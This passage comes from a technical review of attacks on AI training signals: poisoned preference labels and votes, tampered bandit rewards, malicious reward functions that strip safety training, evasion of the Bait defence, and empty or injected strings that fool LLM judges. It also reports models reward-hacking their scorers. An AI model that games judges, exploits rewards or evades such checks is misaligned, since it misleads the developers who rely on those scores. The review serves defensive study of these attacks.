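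‖*g*‖² > *B*²(*K* + μ*K*(*K* − 1))

Here *B* is the largest shift any one reversal produces. With ‖*g*‖ = 20 and *B* = 0.2, the attacker needs at least 100 reversals when μ is 1, at least 312 when μ is 0.1 and at least 10,000 when μ is 0. But in a large dataset, two nearly identical comparisons are enough to bring μ close to 1, and the test is then no more informative than the simpler minimum.

Both results show when an attack is impossible, but neither guarantees that an attack with more reversals will work. The available comparisons may not add up to the direction the attacker needs, and finding the smallest set that does is computationally hard in general. In one test on 50 real comparisons, two search methods recovered exactly the 7 reversals (14% of the labels) that the researchers had used to construct the target, so a solution was certain to exist. The attacker also needs to know the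 whole dataset and the model's features.

A real language model's features change as it learns, so the effect of a reversal depends on the model's current state. The figure of 100 therefore doesn't guarantee a chatbot's safety. The result is more useful for showing that the attack becomes harder as the honest data weighs more strongly against the target.

### Whether the share or the number matters

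Operators need to know whether a fixed number of an attacker's votes becomes less dangerous as the dataset grows. The experiments by Rando and Tramèr and by Fu and colleagues can't settle this, because they varied the amount of poison in datasets of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together. Hilel and colleagues varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately and concluded that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that poisoning attacks on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of general text, need a nearly constant number of samples however large the collection is.

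*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who knows everything about the training process and can construct pairs of answers with whatever features they need. It proves that this attacker can always succeed by adding a number of examples proportional to the size of the existing dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai describe this as the number the attacker needs, but the theorem shows only that it is enough. The paper's lower bound for DPO gets smaller as the dataset grows, and for a large enough dataset it does not rule out success with any number of added examples.

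The bound on reversed labels explains how both patterns can occur, because *g* is a sum over the honest comparisons. Suppose 1,000 comparisons give ‖*g*‖ = 20, so that with β = 0.1 the attacker needs at least 100 reversals, or 10% of the labels. If the operator collects ten times as many comparisons with the same mixture of subjects, ‖*g*‖ rises to about 200 and the minimum to about 1,000, which is still 10%. But if the 9,000 new comparisons don't conflict with the target, ‖*g*‖ stays at 20 and the minimum stays at 100, or 1%. (This leaves out DPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model, which does not grow with the data.)

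Resistance to an attack therefore depends on how much honest data bears on the behaviour the attacker wants to change. Hilel and colleagues' clean examples had nothing to do with their false headlines, so adding more clean examples probably would not help much. Honest data also rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so it rarely teaches the model how to respond to it. An attack on a subject that many people ask about would become harder as the service grew, provided that honest users disagreed with the attacker.

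This explanation fits the results but comes from a simplified model, and no experiment here tests it directly. A direct test would hold the number of poisoned votes constant while adding honest votes on the same question. Until someone runs one, a poisoning budget is most informative when it gives the number of poisoned examples, their share of the whole dataset and their share of the examples on the same subject.

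### Defences for votes and labels

Duplicate labelling gives each comparison to several annotators and uses the majority's choice. If a share *a* of annotators are attackers and the operator assigns three people to each item at random, the chance that attackers form the majority is:

3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³

If three annotators label each item and the majority label is used, attackers who make up 5% of annotators control about 0.7% of the items. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, that would be too little for the backdoor to reach the chatbot in most cases, but still enough to damage the reward model. The 0.7% figure holds only if honest annotators always agree. If each of them independently picks the better answer 75% of the time, two of them disagree on 37.5% of items, and a single attacker in a group of three decides those items. Labelling each item three times also triples the cost.

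A more effective defence, suggested by Rando and Tramèr, is to have different people write the prompts and rank the answers. In the Anthropic dataset, the same annotator did both. If attackers make up 5% of the writers and 5% of the rankers, and the operator pairs people at random, an attacker ranks the answers to another attacker's prompt only 0.25% of the time. Honest people rank the answers to the attackers' other prompts, which trains the reward model to ignore the trigger. This separation takes little effort, but it doesn't protect against attackers who only reverse labels on other people's prompts.

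To check annotators, the operator mixes in comparisons whose correct answer is already known. Someone who reverses one label in five at random has a 99% chance of failing at least one of 20 such checks. Honest annotators also make mistakes, so the operator would have to look for unusually high error rates rather than single errors. A careful attacker can avoid even this by reversing only labels on prompts that contain the trigger, or only close calls. RankPoison selects comparisons between answers of nearly equal quality, for which the operator is unlikely to have a known correct answer. Checks would work better if they included close calls that several trusted annotators had discussed and agreed on.

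Votes need different treatment because normally only one person sees each response. The attack by Hilel and colleagues relies on prompts that supply the text of the answer, so the operator could discard votes on any response whose text is mostly in the prompt. This would discard many votes from people who ask a chatbot to correct or shorten their writing, although the operator could still use those votes to judge editing. The filter would also miss much of the insecure-code attack, where the prompt specified a single setting and the model wrote the rest of the program.

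A stricter check would remove the instructions from the prompt and ask the model the underlying question several times. If the upvoted answer never appears, the vote probably rewards something the prompt supplied, and the operator could discard the vote or ask other people to judge the answer. Hilel and colleagues call for auditing and better filtering of user feedback but did not test either check, so we don't know how many legitimate votes the checks would discard or how well they would work against a determined attacker. Limiting votes per account would also help.

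The checks on labels don't stop an attacker who inserts whole examples, because the labels on those examples may be correct. In Fu and colleagues' brand attack, the edited answer was usually still better than the rejected one, so honest annotators would probably confirm the attacker's label. An operator that collects its own data can keep a record of its models' outputs and reject any response that isn't in it. Users of a public dataset can't do this unless the publisher kept such a record.

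Training methods designed for unreliable labels have not filled this gap. Fu and colleagues tested rDPO, a version of DPO that allows for mistakes in the labels, against an attack that reversed labels on prompts containing a trigger. Quality fell by an average of 28.6 points with rDPO, compared with 30.0 with ordinary DPO. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but an attacker's labels all push the model in the same direction. Another method, IPO, reduced the drop to 22.7 points, but it also changed the model's behaviour more when the trigger was absent.

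## Control of the reward signal

At this access level, the attacker sets or alters the number that the update receives, and may leave no honest judgement in place to counteract the false ones. The attacker may have broken into the scoring service, may change scores on their way through the reward channel, or may be a customer who writes the reward function. In each case, the update receives:

*r*′ = *r* + *a*

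Here *r* is the score an honest scorer would have given and *a* is the attacker's change to it. Researchers usually measure the attacker's budget as the sum of |*a*| over all scores, and sometimes as the number of altered scores.

As with votes, the attacker can reward only what the system does, so they cannot reinforce a behaviour until the optimiser happens to propose it. Several attacks and defences at this level depend on that limit.

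### Scoring harm as helpfulness

Zhao and colleagues tested an attack with complete control of the score, using the same prompt optimiser, requests and number of steps as in their harmful-query attack. They still told the optimiser to make replies more helpful, but gave it a score that measured how harmful each reply was. They repeated the test with Trace, the optimiser that reads a record of each step of the computation, and with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025.

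| Optimiser and model | ASR at the start | Highest ASR afterwards | ΔASR | Harmfulness score at the start | Average harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad, GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.48 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Trace, GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 0.53 | +0.45 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| TextGrad, GPT-5.1 | 0.01 | 0.24 | +0.24 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The same queries gave a ΔASR of −0.02 with the genuine helpfulness score, so replacing the scores changed the result by 50 percentage points, or about 150 of the 300 test requests. The most harmful prompt in the TextGrad run told the model to disregard its safety rules. Each condition was run only once, but chance is unlikely to explain effects this large in three different set-ups.

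The attacker who controlled the reward signal had more influence than the one who relied on harmful queries alone. Over 50 steps of 10 queries, every query was a harmful request and the attacker also replaced all 500 scores. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who replaced a tenth of the scores, or one who replaced all of them while customers asked ordinary questions. The second attacker might achieve little with this method, because almost every answer to an ordinary question, such as one about a late parcel, has a harmfulness score of zero.

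With Trace, the harmfulness score averaged 0.08, the same as at the start. If that score measures roughly the same thing as the ASR, as the matching starting values suggest, no more than about seven of the 50 prompts can have been as harmful as the worst one. An operator who keeps the prompt with the best score would still probably install one of the most harmful, because the falsified score ranks those prompts highest. The risk would be lower if the operator picked a prompt at random.

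GPT-5.1 was harder to corrupt, but an increase from 1% to 24% is still large. In this test it both answered the queries and rewrote the prompt, so the result doesn't show which job it did more safely.

The attack's success on GPT-5.1 is surprising because the model rarely misbehaved at first. If 1% of its replies were harmful, about 90% of opening batches of ten would contain no harmful reply to reward. In a loop that trains weights with GRPO, a group of identical scores provides no learning signal. But a language model that rewrites prompts can attribute low "helpfulness" scores on ten refusals to the refusals themselves, and write a prompt that forbids them. This difference may explain the result, though Zhao and colleagues did not test it. If it does, loops that rewrite prompts would be more exposed to false scores than loops that train weights.

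A bare number also gives the operator little to inspect. Anyone reading a written critique would find it odd if it praised harmful replies, but a score of 0.9 looks the same whatever it measures. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent scorers and investigating large disagreements.

### How little false reward can be enough

Research on a simpler kind of learner shows that an attacker may not need to change many scores. Suppose the online shop splits its traffic between a strict prompt and a generous one, and its software sends more customers to whichever scores better. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among fixed options and sees a score only for the one it chose. A common rule for making the choice, UCB1, gives each option an index and picks the highest:

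index = average score so far + √(2 ln *T* / *n*)

*T* is the number of chats so far and *n* is the number that used this option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for an option the software has rarely tried, so the software tries every option again from time to time.

The strict prompt's true average is 0.9 out of 1 and the generous prompt's is 0.5. An attacker who wants the generous prompt to win lowers the strict prompt's scores to an average of 0.4 whenever the software tries it. The generous prompt now appears better by a gap Δ of 0.1. The software goes on trying the strict prompt only until the bonus is too small to make up for that gap, which happens once twice the bonus is less than Δ:

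2√(2 ln *T* / *n*) < Δ, or *n* > 8 ln *T* / Δ²

*Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) includes a proof that the expected number of tries exceeds this figure by at most a small constant. For a million chats, the figure is about 11,000. The attacker alters each of those scores by 0.5, for a total change of about 5,500, and the generous prompt handles the other 989,000 or so chats. The 11,000 and 5,500 are upper limits. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives 6 ln *T* / Δ², or about 8,300 tries, for a version of the rule with a slightly smaller bonus.

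A larger lie costs less in total:

| Average that the attacker reports for the strict prompt | Change per score | Apparent gap Δ | Altered scores (upper limit) | Total change (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 11,000 | 5,500 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1,230 | 860 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 440 | 400 |

Going from 0.4 to 0.2 makes each falsification of the reward 40% larger but triples the apparent gap. The number of tries is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to a ninth.

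Raising the generous prompt's scores would take far more tampering. To move its average from 0.5 to 1.0, the attacker would have to add 0.5 in nearly every chat, because the software would be using that prompt nearly all the time. The additions would total about 500,000. Lowering the alternative's scores takes less tampering because the learner soon stops trying the alternative, and so stops collecting the evidence that would show those scores were false.

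Jun, Ma and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) that the total change grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In the shop's case, ten times as many chats would raise the limit on altered scores by only 17%, from about 11,000 to 12,900. Their proofs cover a generalised form of UCB1 and ε-greedy, a rule that normally picks the option with the best average but sometimes picks one at random. The attacker does not need to know the true averages in advance, because it can estimate them during the attack.

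In one simulation, ε-greedy chose the worse of two options in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 rounds without the attack. A UCB learner chose the worse option in all but two of 10 million rounds under attack and in 156 rounds without it. Jun and colleagues had in mind commercial systems, such as those that choose news articles. In these systems, separate programs collect the rewards, match them to the choices that earned them and update the learner, and an attacker could alter the rewards as they pass between programs.

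A later attack, described in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020), needs even less change to the rewards. Each time the learner tries a rival option, the attacker pushes that option's average down by a larger margin, so the exploration bonus takes longer and longer to make up the difference. The total change grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and Zuo proved that no attack on UCB can succeed with much less. The same method does not work on ε-greedy, which keeps picking options at random however bad they look. Zuo therefore suggests that UCB, despite its popularity, may be among the easiest rules to exploit.

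The attacks that need the fewest alterations work only if the attacker can report scores of any size. If the shop's scores typically varied by about 0.1, a single reported score of around −0.7 would keep the strict prompt out of use for a million chats under the rule Zuo studied. The shop's scale runs from 0 to 1, so software that rejects impossible values would block this score. The attacker could still succeed by reporting zeros, but would need up to 440 alterations, according to the table.

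A cap on how far each score can move would be a stronger defence, if the operator could enforce one. Jun and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed amount from every rival prompt's score works only if that amount exceeds the largest true gap, which here is 0.4. An attacker limited to changes of 0.3 would also have to raise the generous prompt's scores, so the total amount of tampering would grow with every chat.

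### A small total still needs complete access

The 11,000 altered scores are only 1.1% of the total, but they are all of the strict prompt's scores. If the attacker can reach only a share *f* of those scores and sets that share to zero, the strict prompt's average becomes 0.9(1 − *f*), which falls below 0.5 only if *f* is more than 44%. An attacker who has compromised one of five scoring servers, and so can reach a fifth of the scores, could not reverse the ranking by lowering scores, however long the attack lasted. A threat model for this level should therefore give both the total change and the share of each option's scores that the attacker can reach.

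The concentration of false scores also helps the operator find them. If the shop rescored 300 random chats with a trusted copy of the judge, it would have about a 96% chance of including at least one altered score when 1.1% were false, but only about 31% when the attacker made larger changes to fewer scores, altering 0.12%. Rescoring ten chats that used the abandoned strict prompt would expose either attack, because the attacker altered the score of every chat that used it. The most useful scores to check are therefore those of options the loop has abandoned. This check can detect tampering with the reward channel, but if the trusted copy has the same corrupted weights as the judge, their scores will match.

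It is uncertain how far the bandit results apply to language models, because a bandit learner chooses among fixed options, while a training run or a prompt optimiser creates new behaviour. Still, the results suggest that Zhao and colleagues may have replaced many more scores than their attack needed. Falsifying only the scores of refusals, or only the scores in the first few batches, would test whether an attack on prompt optimisation can also succeed with few false scores.

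### Targets that no cheap attack can reach

An attacker who controls the scores can't always get what they want with little tampering, even though they can in the two-prompt example. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves this for one class of decision problems and gives a test that separates the vulnerable cases from the robust ones.

The class is that of linear decision problems. A list of numerical features φ describes each action in each situation, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features:

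reward = φ · θ

The learner has to estimate the unknown weights θ. Its current action may also affect which situations come later, and this effect is similarly linear in the features. The attacker has a target policy, which specifies an action for each situation, and succeeds if the share of episodes in which the learner departs from that policy shrinks towards zero. An attack is efficient if the total change it makes is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average change per episode shrinks towards zero.

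The test looks for a set of false weights that would make the target policy best. It maximises a margin ε under three conditions:

- In every situation the target policy reaches, the target action beats each alternative by at least ε, counting later rewards.
- The target action keeps its true reward, so the attacker pays nothing while the learner obeys.
- The false weights stay within a fixed size.

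This is a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve reliably. If the best possible ε is positive, an attack that needs little tampering exists against any learner whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. If ε is zero or negative, no such attack works on every learner of this kind. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call these cases intrinsically robust, and they prove the result with an ordinary learning algorithm with no special defences.

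An attacker cannot always make the learner choose the target policy. Suppose the shop has a third refund policy, paying half of a late refund, and the attacker wants the shop to choose it. The learner describes each policy by two features, firmness and generosity. Refusing late refunds is (1, 0), paying them in full is (0, 1), and paying half is (½, ½). The true scores are 0.9 for refusing, 0.3 for paying in full and 0.6 for paying half.

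Under any weights, the policy of paying half scores exactly the average of the other two policies, so it cannot score higher than both. The attacker's best possible margin is zero, when all three tie.

The attacker could report a score of 0.4 every time the learner tries either of the other policies. But the learner also repeatedly sees 0.6 for paying half, and the only weights that fit those scores add up to 1.2. It therefore estimates at least one of the other policies at about 0.6 or higher and keeps trying it. The attacker must falsify the score each time, so the number of false scores grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

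This robustness holds only for a particular target. An attacker who would accept full refunds can get them with little tampering by lowering the score for refusal to 0.1, which makes half refunds appear to score 0.2 and leaves full refunds highest at 0.3. The robustness also depends on how the learner describes the options. If the learner keeps a separate average for each policy, it would not detect that the false scores were inconsistent, and the attacker could lower its estimates of both rival policies as easily as in the two-prompt case.

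Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their prediction on three standard control tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a two-legged robot run and balancing a pendulum. None of these is linear, so they trained a neural network to find features that made each task approximately linear. The network learned different features on each attempt, and the same task was sometimes judged vulnerable and sometimes robust. They collected 100 learned versions judged vulnerable and 100 judged robust, and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

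| Task | Predicted vulnerable: attack reached its goal | Predicted robust: attack failed to reach its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test's "vulnerable" verdicts were almost always right, but its "robust" verdicts were wrong in 7% to 12% of cases, too often for an operator to rely on the test as the only protection. The proof applies only to the learned linear version of the task, as Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can yet run the test on a language model, whose features change during training. The theorem is useful here mainly as a warning that an attacker who controls the scores may not control the outcome.

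### Customers who write the reward

The customer of a reinforcement-learning service writes the reward function, so protecting the reward channel does not stop a malicious customer. The provider generates the answers, updates the weights and hosts the resulting model. It needs to protect the model's safety training, which a malicious reward function can remove.

Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, carried out this attack on Tinker, a commercial training service, at a cost that could be as low as $20. They drew harmful requests from a public dataset and had another model reward the most harmful answers. On three safety tests, the average harmfulness score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 1.9 to 66.6. (Huang and colleagues print a starting average of 0.21, which leaves out one of the three tests.)

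After training, the model also helped with a type of software attack that was not in the dataset. Its written reasoning changed from planning a refusal to planning how to comply, although the reward was based only on its final answers. The researchers deleted the harmful model after the experiment.

The attack starts from a model that nearly always refuses, so it needs some difference between answers to reinforce. GRPO amplifies small differences in reward because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If 15 of 16 answers score 0 and one slightly evasive answer scores 1 out of 10, that answer has an advantage of about +3.9, the same as if it had scored 9. The model learns to be slightly evasive, some of its next answers go a little further, and the reward function gives those higher scores in turn.

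Cao (2025), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, measured how quickly this happens when an attacker downloads the model and runs the training. With one to five harmful prompts, two of three small open models went from refusing to giving detailed harmful answers within 50 training steps. The third, Qwen2.5-7B, scored only 2.5 on a ten-point harmfulness scale at step 50 and took 200 steps to reach 7.9.

Some of that measured harm may not be real. The attack trained models to score highly on the same kind of scale that Cao used to evaluate them, so they could also learn to exploit the scorer, which is a form of reward hacking. One answer that Cao prints from late in an attack is a string of repeated technical-sounding words with no usable content.

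### Refusals that leave nothing to reward

Cao's defence, called reward neutralisation, removes the differences in score that the attack relies on. Before releasing the model, the developer uses reinforcement learning to teach it to refuse harmful requests as briefly as possible, with no explanation or alternative suggestions. When an attacker later samples 16 answers, all 16 are short refusals with about the same low score, so their advantages are all zero and the update changes nothing.

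The refusals have to be nearly uniform for this to work. If the model gives a partly compliant answer 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 will contain at least one, and GRPO will reinforce it strongly. At 0.1%, about 1.6% of groups will contain one. Safety training that only makes compliance uncommon therefore delays the attack, while Cao's method tries to prevent compliance entirely.

Cao trained each model on 60 to 80 prompts in each of two areas, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, then attacked it with 20 new prompts from each.

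| Model | Undefended, step 50 | Undefended, step 200 | Defended, step 50 | Defended, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 8.9 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 8.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(Harmfulness runs from 0 to 10.)

These are large differences, but two of the defended models were at or near their highest scores when the test ended, so a longer attack might have raised their scores further. The defence also covers only the areas the developer trained for. Cao does not report whether the defended models remained useful for ordinary work. A model trained to refuse in a few words might, for example, also refuse a chemistry student's legitimate questions.

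Cao argues that the defence works against any malicious reward, but the experiments used only one kind, so they don't support such a broad claim. The attacker writes the reward function and can change it. If the refusals still differed in length or tone, the attacker could reward longer refusals, which could bring back some variety, and then switch to a reward that selects from it. Someone who has downloaded the weights could also skip rewards and train the model directly on written examples of compliance. A customer of a training service who controls only tasks and scores cannot do that, so reward neutralisation may suit these services better than the open models for which Cao designed it.

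### Testing the customer's reward function

The defence that Huang and colleagues propose, Bait, tests the reward function while the training runs. The provider first trains a separate model to answer harmful requests. In each group of 24 answers, it replaces six of the customer's model's answers with answers from this bait model and sends all 24 for scoring without saying which are which. It then calculates the reward divergence:

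δ = average score of bait answers − average score of the other answers

A benign reward function should score harmful answers below the model's own, so δ should be negative. If δ is zero or positive, the provider reverses the sign of every reward in the group, and training pushes the model away from whatever the customer tried to reinforce. For example, if a malicious function gives the six bait answers an average of 8 and the model's 18 refusals an average of 1, δ is +7. The provider then flips the rewards, and training most strongly discourages the most evasive refusal. The update does not include the bait answers themselves.

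Tinker does not let customers change its update code, so Huang and colleagues tested the defence on their own system with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the main attack, 20% of the tasks were harmful requests and the rest were ordinary tasks of one of three kinds: a number game, household chores in a text simulation, or online shopping.

| Ordinary task | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness with Bait | Task accuracy, undefended | Task accuracy with Bait |
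|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Household chores | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

In the number game, Bait kept harmfulness at the original model's level of 6.75. It was less dependable on the other two tasks, where results varied widely over three runs (14.5 ± 11.5 and 22.0 ± 14.0). The attack probably did considerable damage in at least some of those runs. Task accuracy hardly changed, so an honest customer would lose little. The provider would need about 4% more computing time and 47% more GPU memory, mostly to keep the bait model running.

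Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups that a harmful function had scored. Early in training, it also wrongly flagged as many as 75% of ordinary groups. At that stage, the model fails almost every task, so all 24 answers score zero, δ is zero, and the rule counts the tie as harmful. These false alarms did little harm because reversing the sign of zeros doesn't change the update. Treating ties as harmless would probably remove most of these false alarms.

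A group with a few successes is more worrying. If one of the model's 18 answers and one of the six bait answers solve an ordinary task, δ is positive, and the provider punishes the correct answer. The accuracy figures suggest that this was rare or that the models recovered from it.

### A customer who knows about the bait

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how Bait works. This attacker can guess which answers are bait, because they are usually the most harmful in the group. In the attack, called Excision, the malicious reward function sets the highest scores in each group to zero before returning them. This lowers the bait's average score and can make δ negative.

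At its most effective setting, Excision increased the share of harmful groups that Bait missed from about 5% to about 30%. However, the trained model was no more harmful, scoring 6.2 compared with 6.9 for the simple attack. The attacker could not tell the bait from the model's own most harmful answers, so Excision also zeroed the answers that the attacker most wanted to reinforce. With no defence, Excision reduced the attack's final harmfulness from 28.6 to 18.9.

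The number of bait answers matters against this attacker. With one bait answer in 24, the simple attack still failed (6.1), but Excision reached 13.7, because the attacker can hide the bait by zeroing a single score and loses little by doing so. A provider that tested only against the simple attack would have concluded that one bait answer was enough.

Excision identifies bait only by its score, but the bait comes from a different model and may also differ in style, length or formatting. A customer who trained a classifier to recognise the provider's bait could set only those answers' scores to zero. Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often Bait misses a harmful group, but it offers little reassurance here. With six bait answers, a ten-point scale and an average divergence of 7, the limit is about 46% for the simple attack. For an attacker who recognised all the bait and lowered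 each score by 7, the limit would exceed 100% and so guarantee nothing.

Bait also detects only the kinds of harm that the provider thought to include. A reward function that favoured one brand or insecure code could score the standard bait answers low and pass every check. On the other hand, a security company training a model to generate attacks to test its own defences might look malicious. After repeated flags, a provider could contact the customer instead of silently reversing the rewards, though it would first have to exclude the early false alarms.

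Reward neutralisation changes the model before anyone attacks it and remains in the weights when they are shared, while Bait needs a provider that runs every update and can insert its own answers. Neither study tested the two defences together. They might complement each other, since uniform refusals would leave Excision fewer harmful answers to hide among, but if every model refused briefly, the bait would also be easier to recognise.

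### A wrong reward with no attacker

A faulty reward can shape a widely used model for months before its developer finds the cause. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors with GPT-5.1. After that model launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was checking the model's verbal habits because of complaints that it was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause at that point.

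The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to a personality setting called "Nerdy". Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used this setting, but they contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as common there as in other responses. The reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style had been giving higher scores to creature metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same task without those words.

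The reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that setting. According to OpenAI, this happened because reinforcement learning does not confine a habit to the conditions in which it was rewarded, and because developers had reused some of the model's answers as training examples. OpenAI withdrew the setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 despite never having the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress these mentions.

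*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* cites the episode as an example of how little developers monitor models' behaviour during reinforcement learning, and reports that the problem went unnoticed until a leaked system prompt attracted public attention. OpenAI says its staff were investigating months earlier. Even by that account, the first clues came from users who found the model odd, and no training metric flagged the problem. The model was learning to score higher on the faulty reward, as it would with any working reward.

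The episode is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour, because developers test for that before release. It is more relevant to an attacker with a modest aim, such as making a model recommend one company's products slightly more often. Goblins stand out in most answers, but a brand name in a shopping recommendation would look normal. OpenAI's method of comparing the scores of answers with and without a particular word could reveal such a bias, but only to someone who already suspected which word was involved.

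## Knowledge of the scorer without control of it

Knowing how a scorer works makes an attacker's other kinds of access more effective, though it doesn't let the attacker change any scores. This knowledge comes in five degrees.

| What the attacker has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Trying tricks that work on many scorers |
| The system's responses | Sorting queries by the replies they draw |
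| Scores for text the attacker submits | Searching for text that the scorer overrates |
| A similar public model | Unlimited private rehearsal before attacking the real scorer |
| The scorer's weights | Calculating which changes to a text or image raise the score |

Seeing the system's responses is enough for the fake reward attack, in which Zhao and colleagues matched fake scores to the replies each query was likely to get. But responses reveal more about the system than about the scorer. An attacker who has the scorer's weights can compute any score, but may not know how the shop's assistant replies to a given question.

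### Searching against a readable score

Suppose an attacker can send replies to the shop's judge and read the scores, perhaps because the judge is a commercial service open to anyone. The attacker writes many versions of one reply, all equally good, and keeps the version with the highest score. Each score is the reply's true quality plus an error, so the attacker is selecting for error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score is too high by the following average amounts:

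| Versions tried | Average error in the best score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

If every version of a reply deserves 6 out of 10 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 versions gets about 7.3 and the highest-scoring of 10,000 gets about 7.9. The gain is useful only if the judge repeats its errors. If the same reply gets 6 on one run and 7 on the next, the winner's advantage disappears when the loop scores it again.

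Even strict rate limits leave an attacker with much of the gain, because the gain grows slowly with the number of attempts. Cutting an attacker from 10,000 attempts to 100 reduces the gain by only about a third. To halve it, the operator would have to allow only about 25 attempts.

Coarse scores hide small differences between versions. If the judge returns whole numbers, about 16 of the 100 versions in the example score 7, and the attacker can't tell which of them is best. The attacker's average gain falls from about 1.25 points to 0.87. With 10,000 versions, a few reach 8, so the gain falls only from 1.9 to 1.6. Coarse scores therefore work best alongside a strict rate limit. They help only if the loop itself uses the precise score. If the loop also rounds, it rewards every 7 equally, so the attacker doesn't need to know which is best.

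An attacker can also learn from each score instead of guessing at random. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, an attack that chooses among eight style changes, such as lengthening an answer or altering its tone, while trying to preserve the answer's meaning. BITE treats the choice as a bandit problem, like the shop's choice between two prompts, but also considers the question and current answer. A language model makes the edit, the judge scores the result, and BITE updates its estimate of which edits this judge rewards.

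With 25 interactions per attack, BITE raised scores by 1 to 2 points on a nine-point scale, against judges that included o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yang and colleagues also report a success rate above 65%, but they count any increase over the original score as a success. Random scoring errors alone would usually put the best of 25 versions above the original. The size of the increase is better evidence, and it suggests that a limit of 25 attempts would not have protected these judges.

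### Empty answers that fool many judges

Some attacks require no knowledge of the particular judge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was producing only short phrases that announce a solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these phrases as correct.

They then gave various judges ten such responses, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of reasoning questions. The judges also saw the reference answer, so they only had to notice that the response contained no answer.

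| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst combination of response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained judge) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a vote over five attempts did not reliably lower the rate. The average fell to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question, so that the judge compared only the response and the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning.

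The last row shows the benefit of retraining. Zhao, Liu and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

A customer of the shop can't use this flaw directly, because the assistant writes the responses. A model in training can exploit it without outside help, because it produces many answers and learns from the score of each one, which amounts to searching for answers that score highly.

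### Using the judge's own weights

Attackers with more knowledge can search for such strings systematically. JudgeDeceiver, a 2024 attack by Shi and colleagues, optimises an injected string that makes a judge prefer the attacker's response. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) note that these strings usually look unnatural and that a model in training would be unlikely to produce them by chance. Their attack, *AdvJudge-Zero*, instead uses the judge's own model to find short strings that are likely to begin a solution, then keeps those that change the judge's verdict from "no" to "yes".

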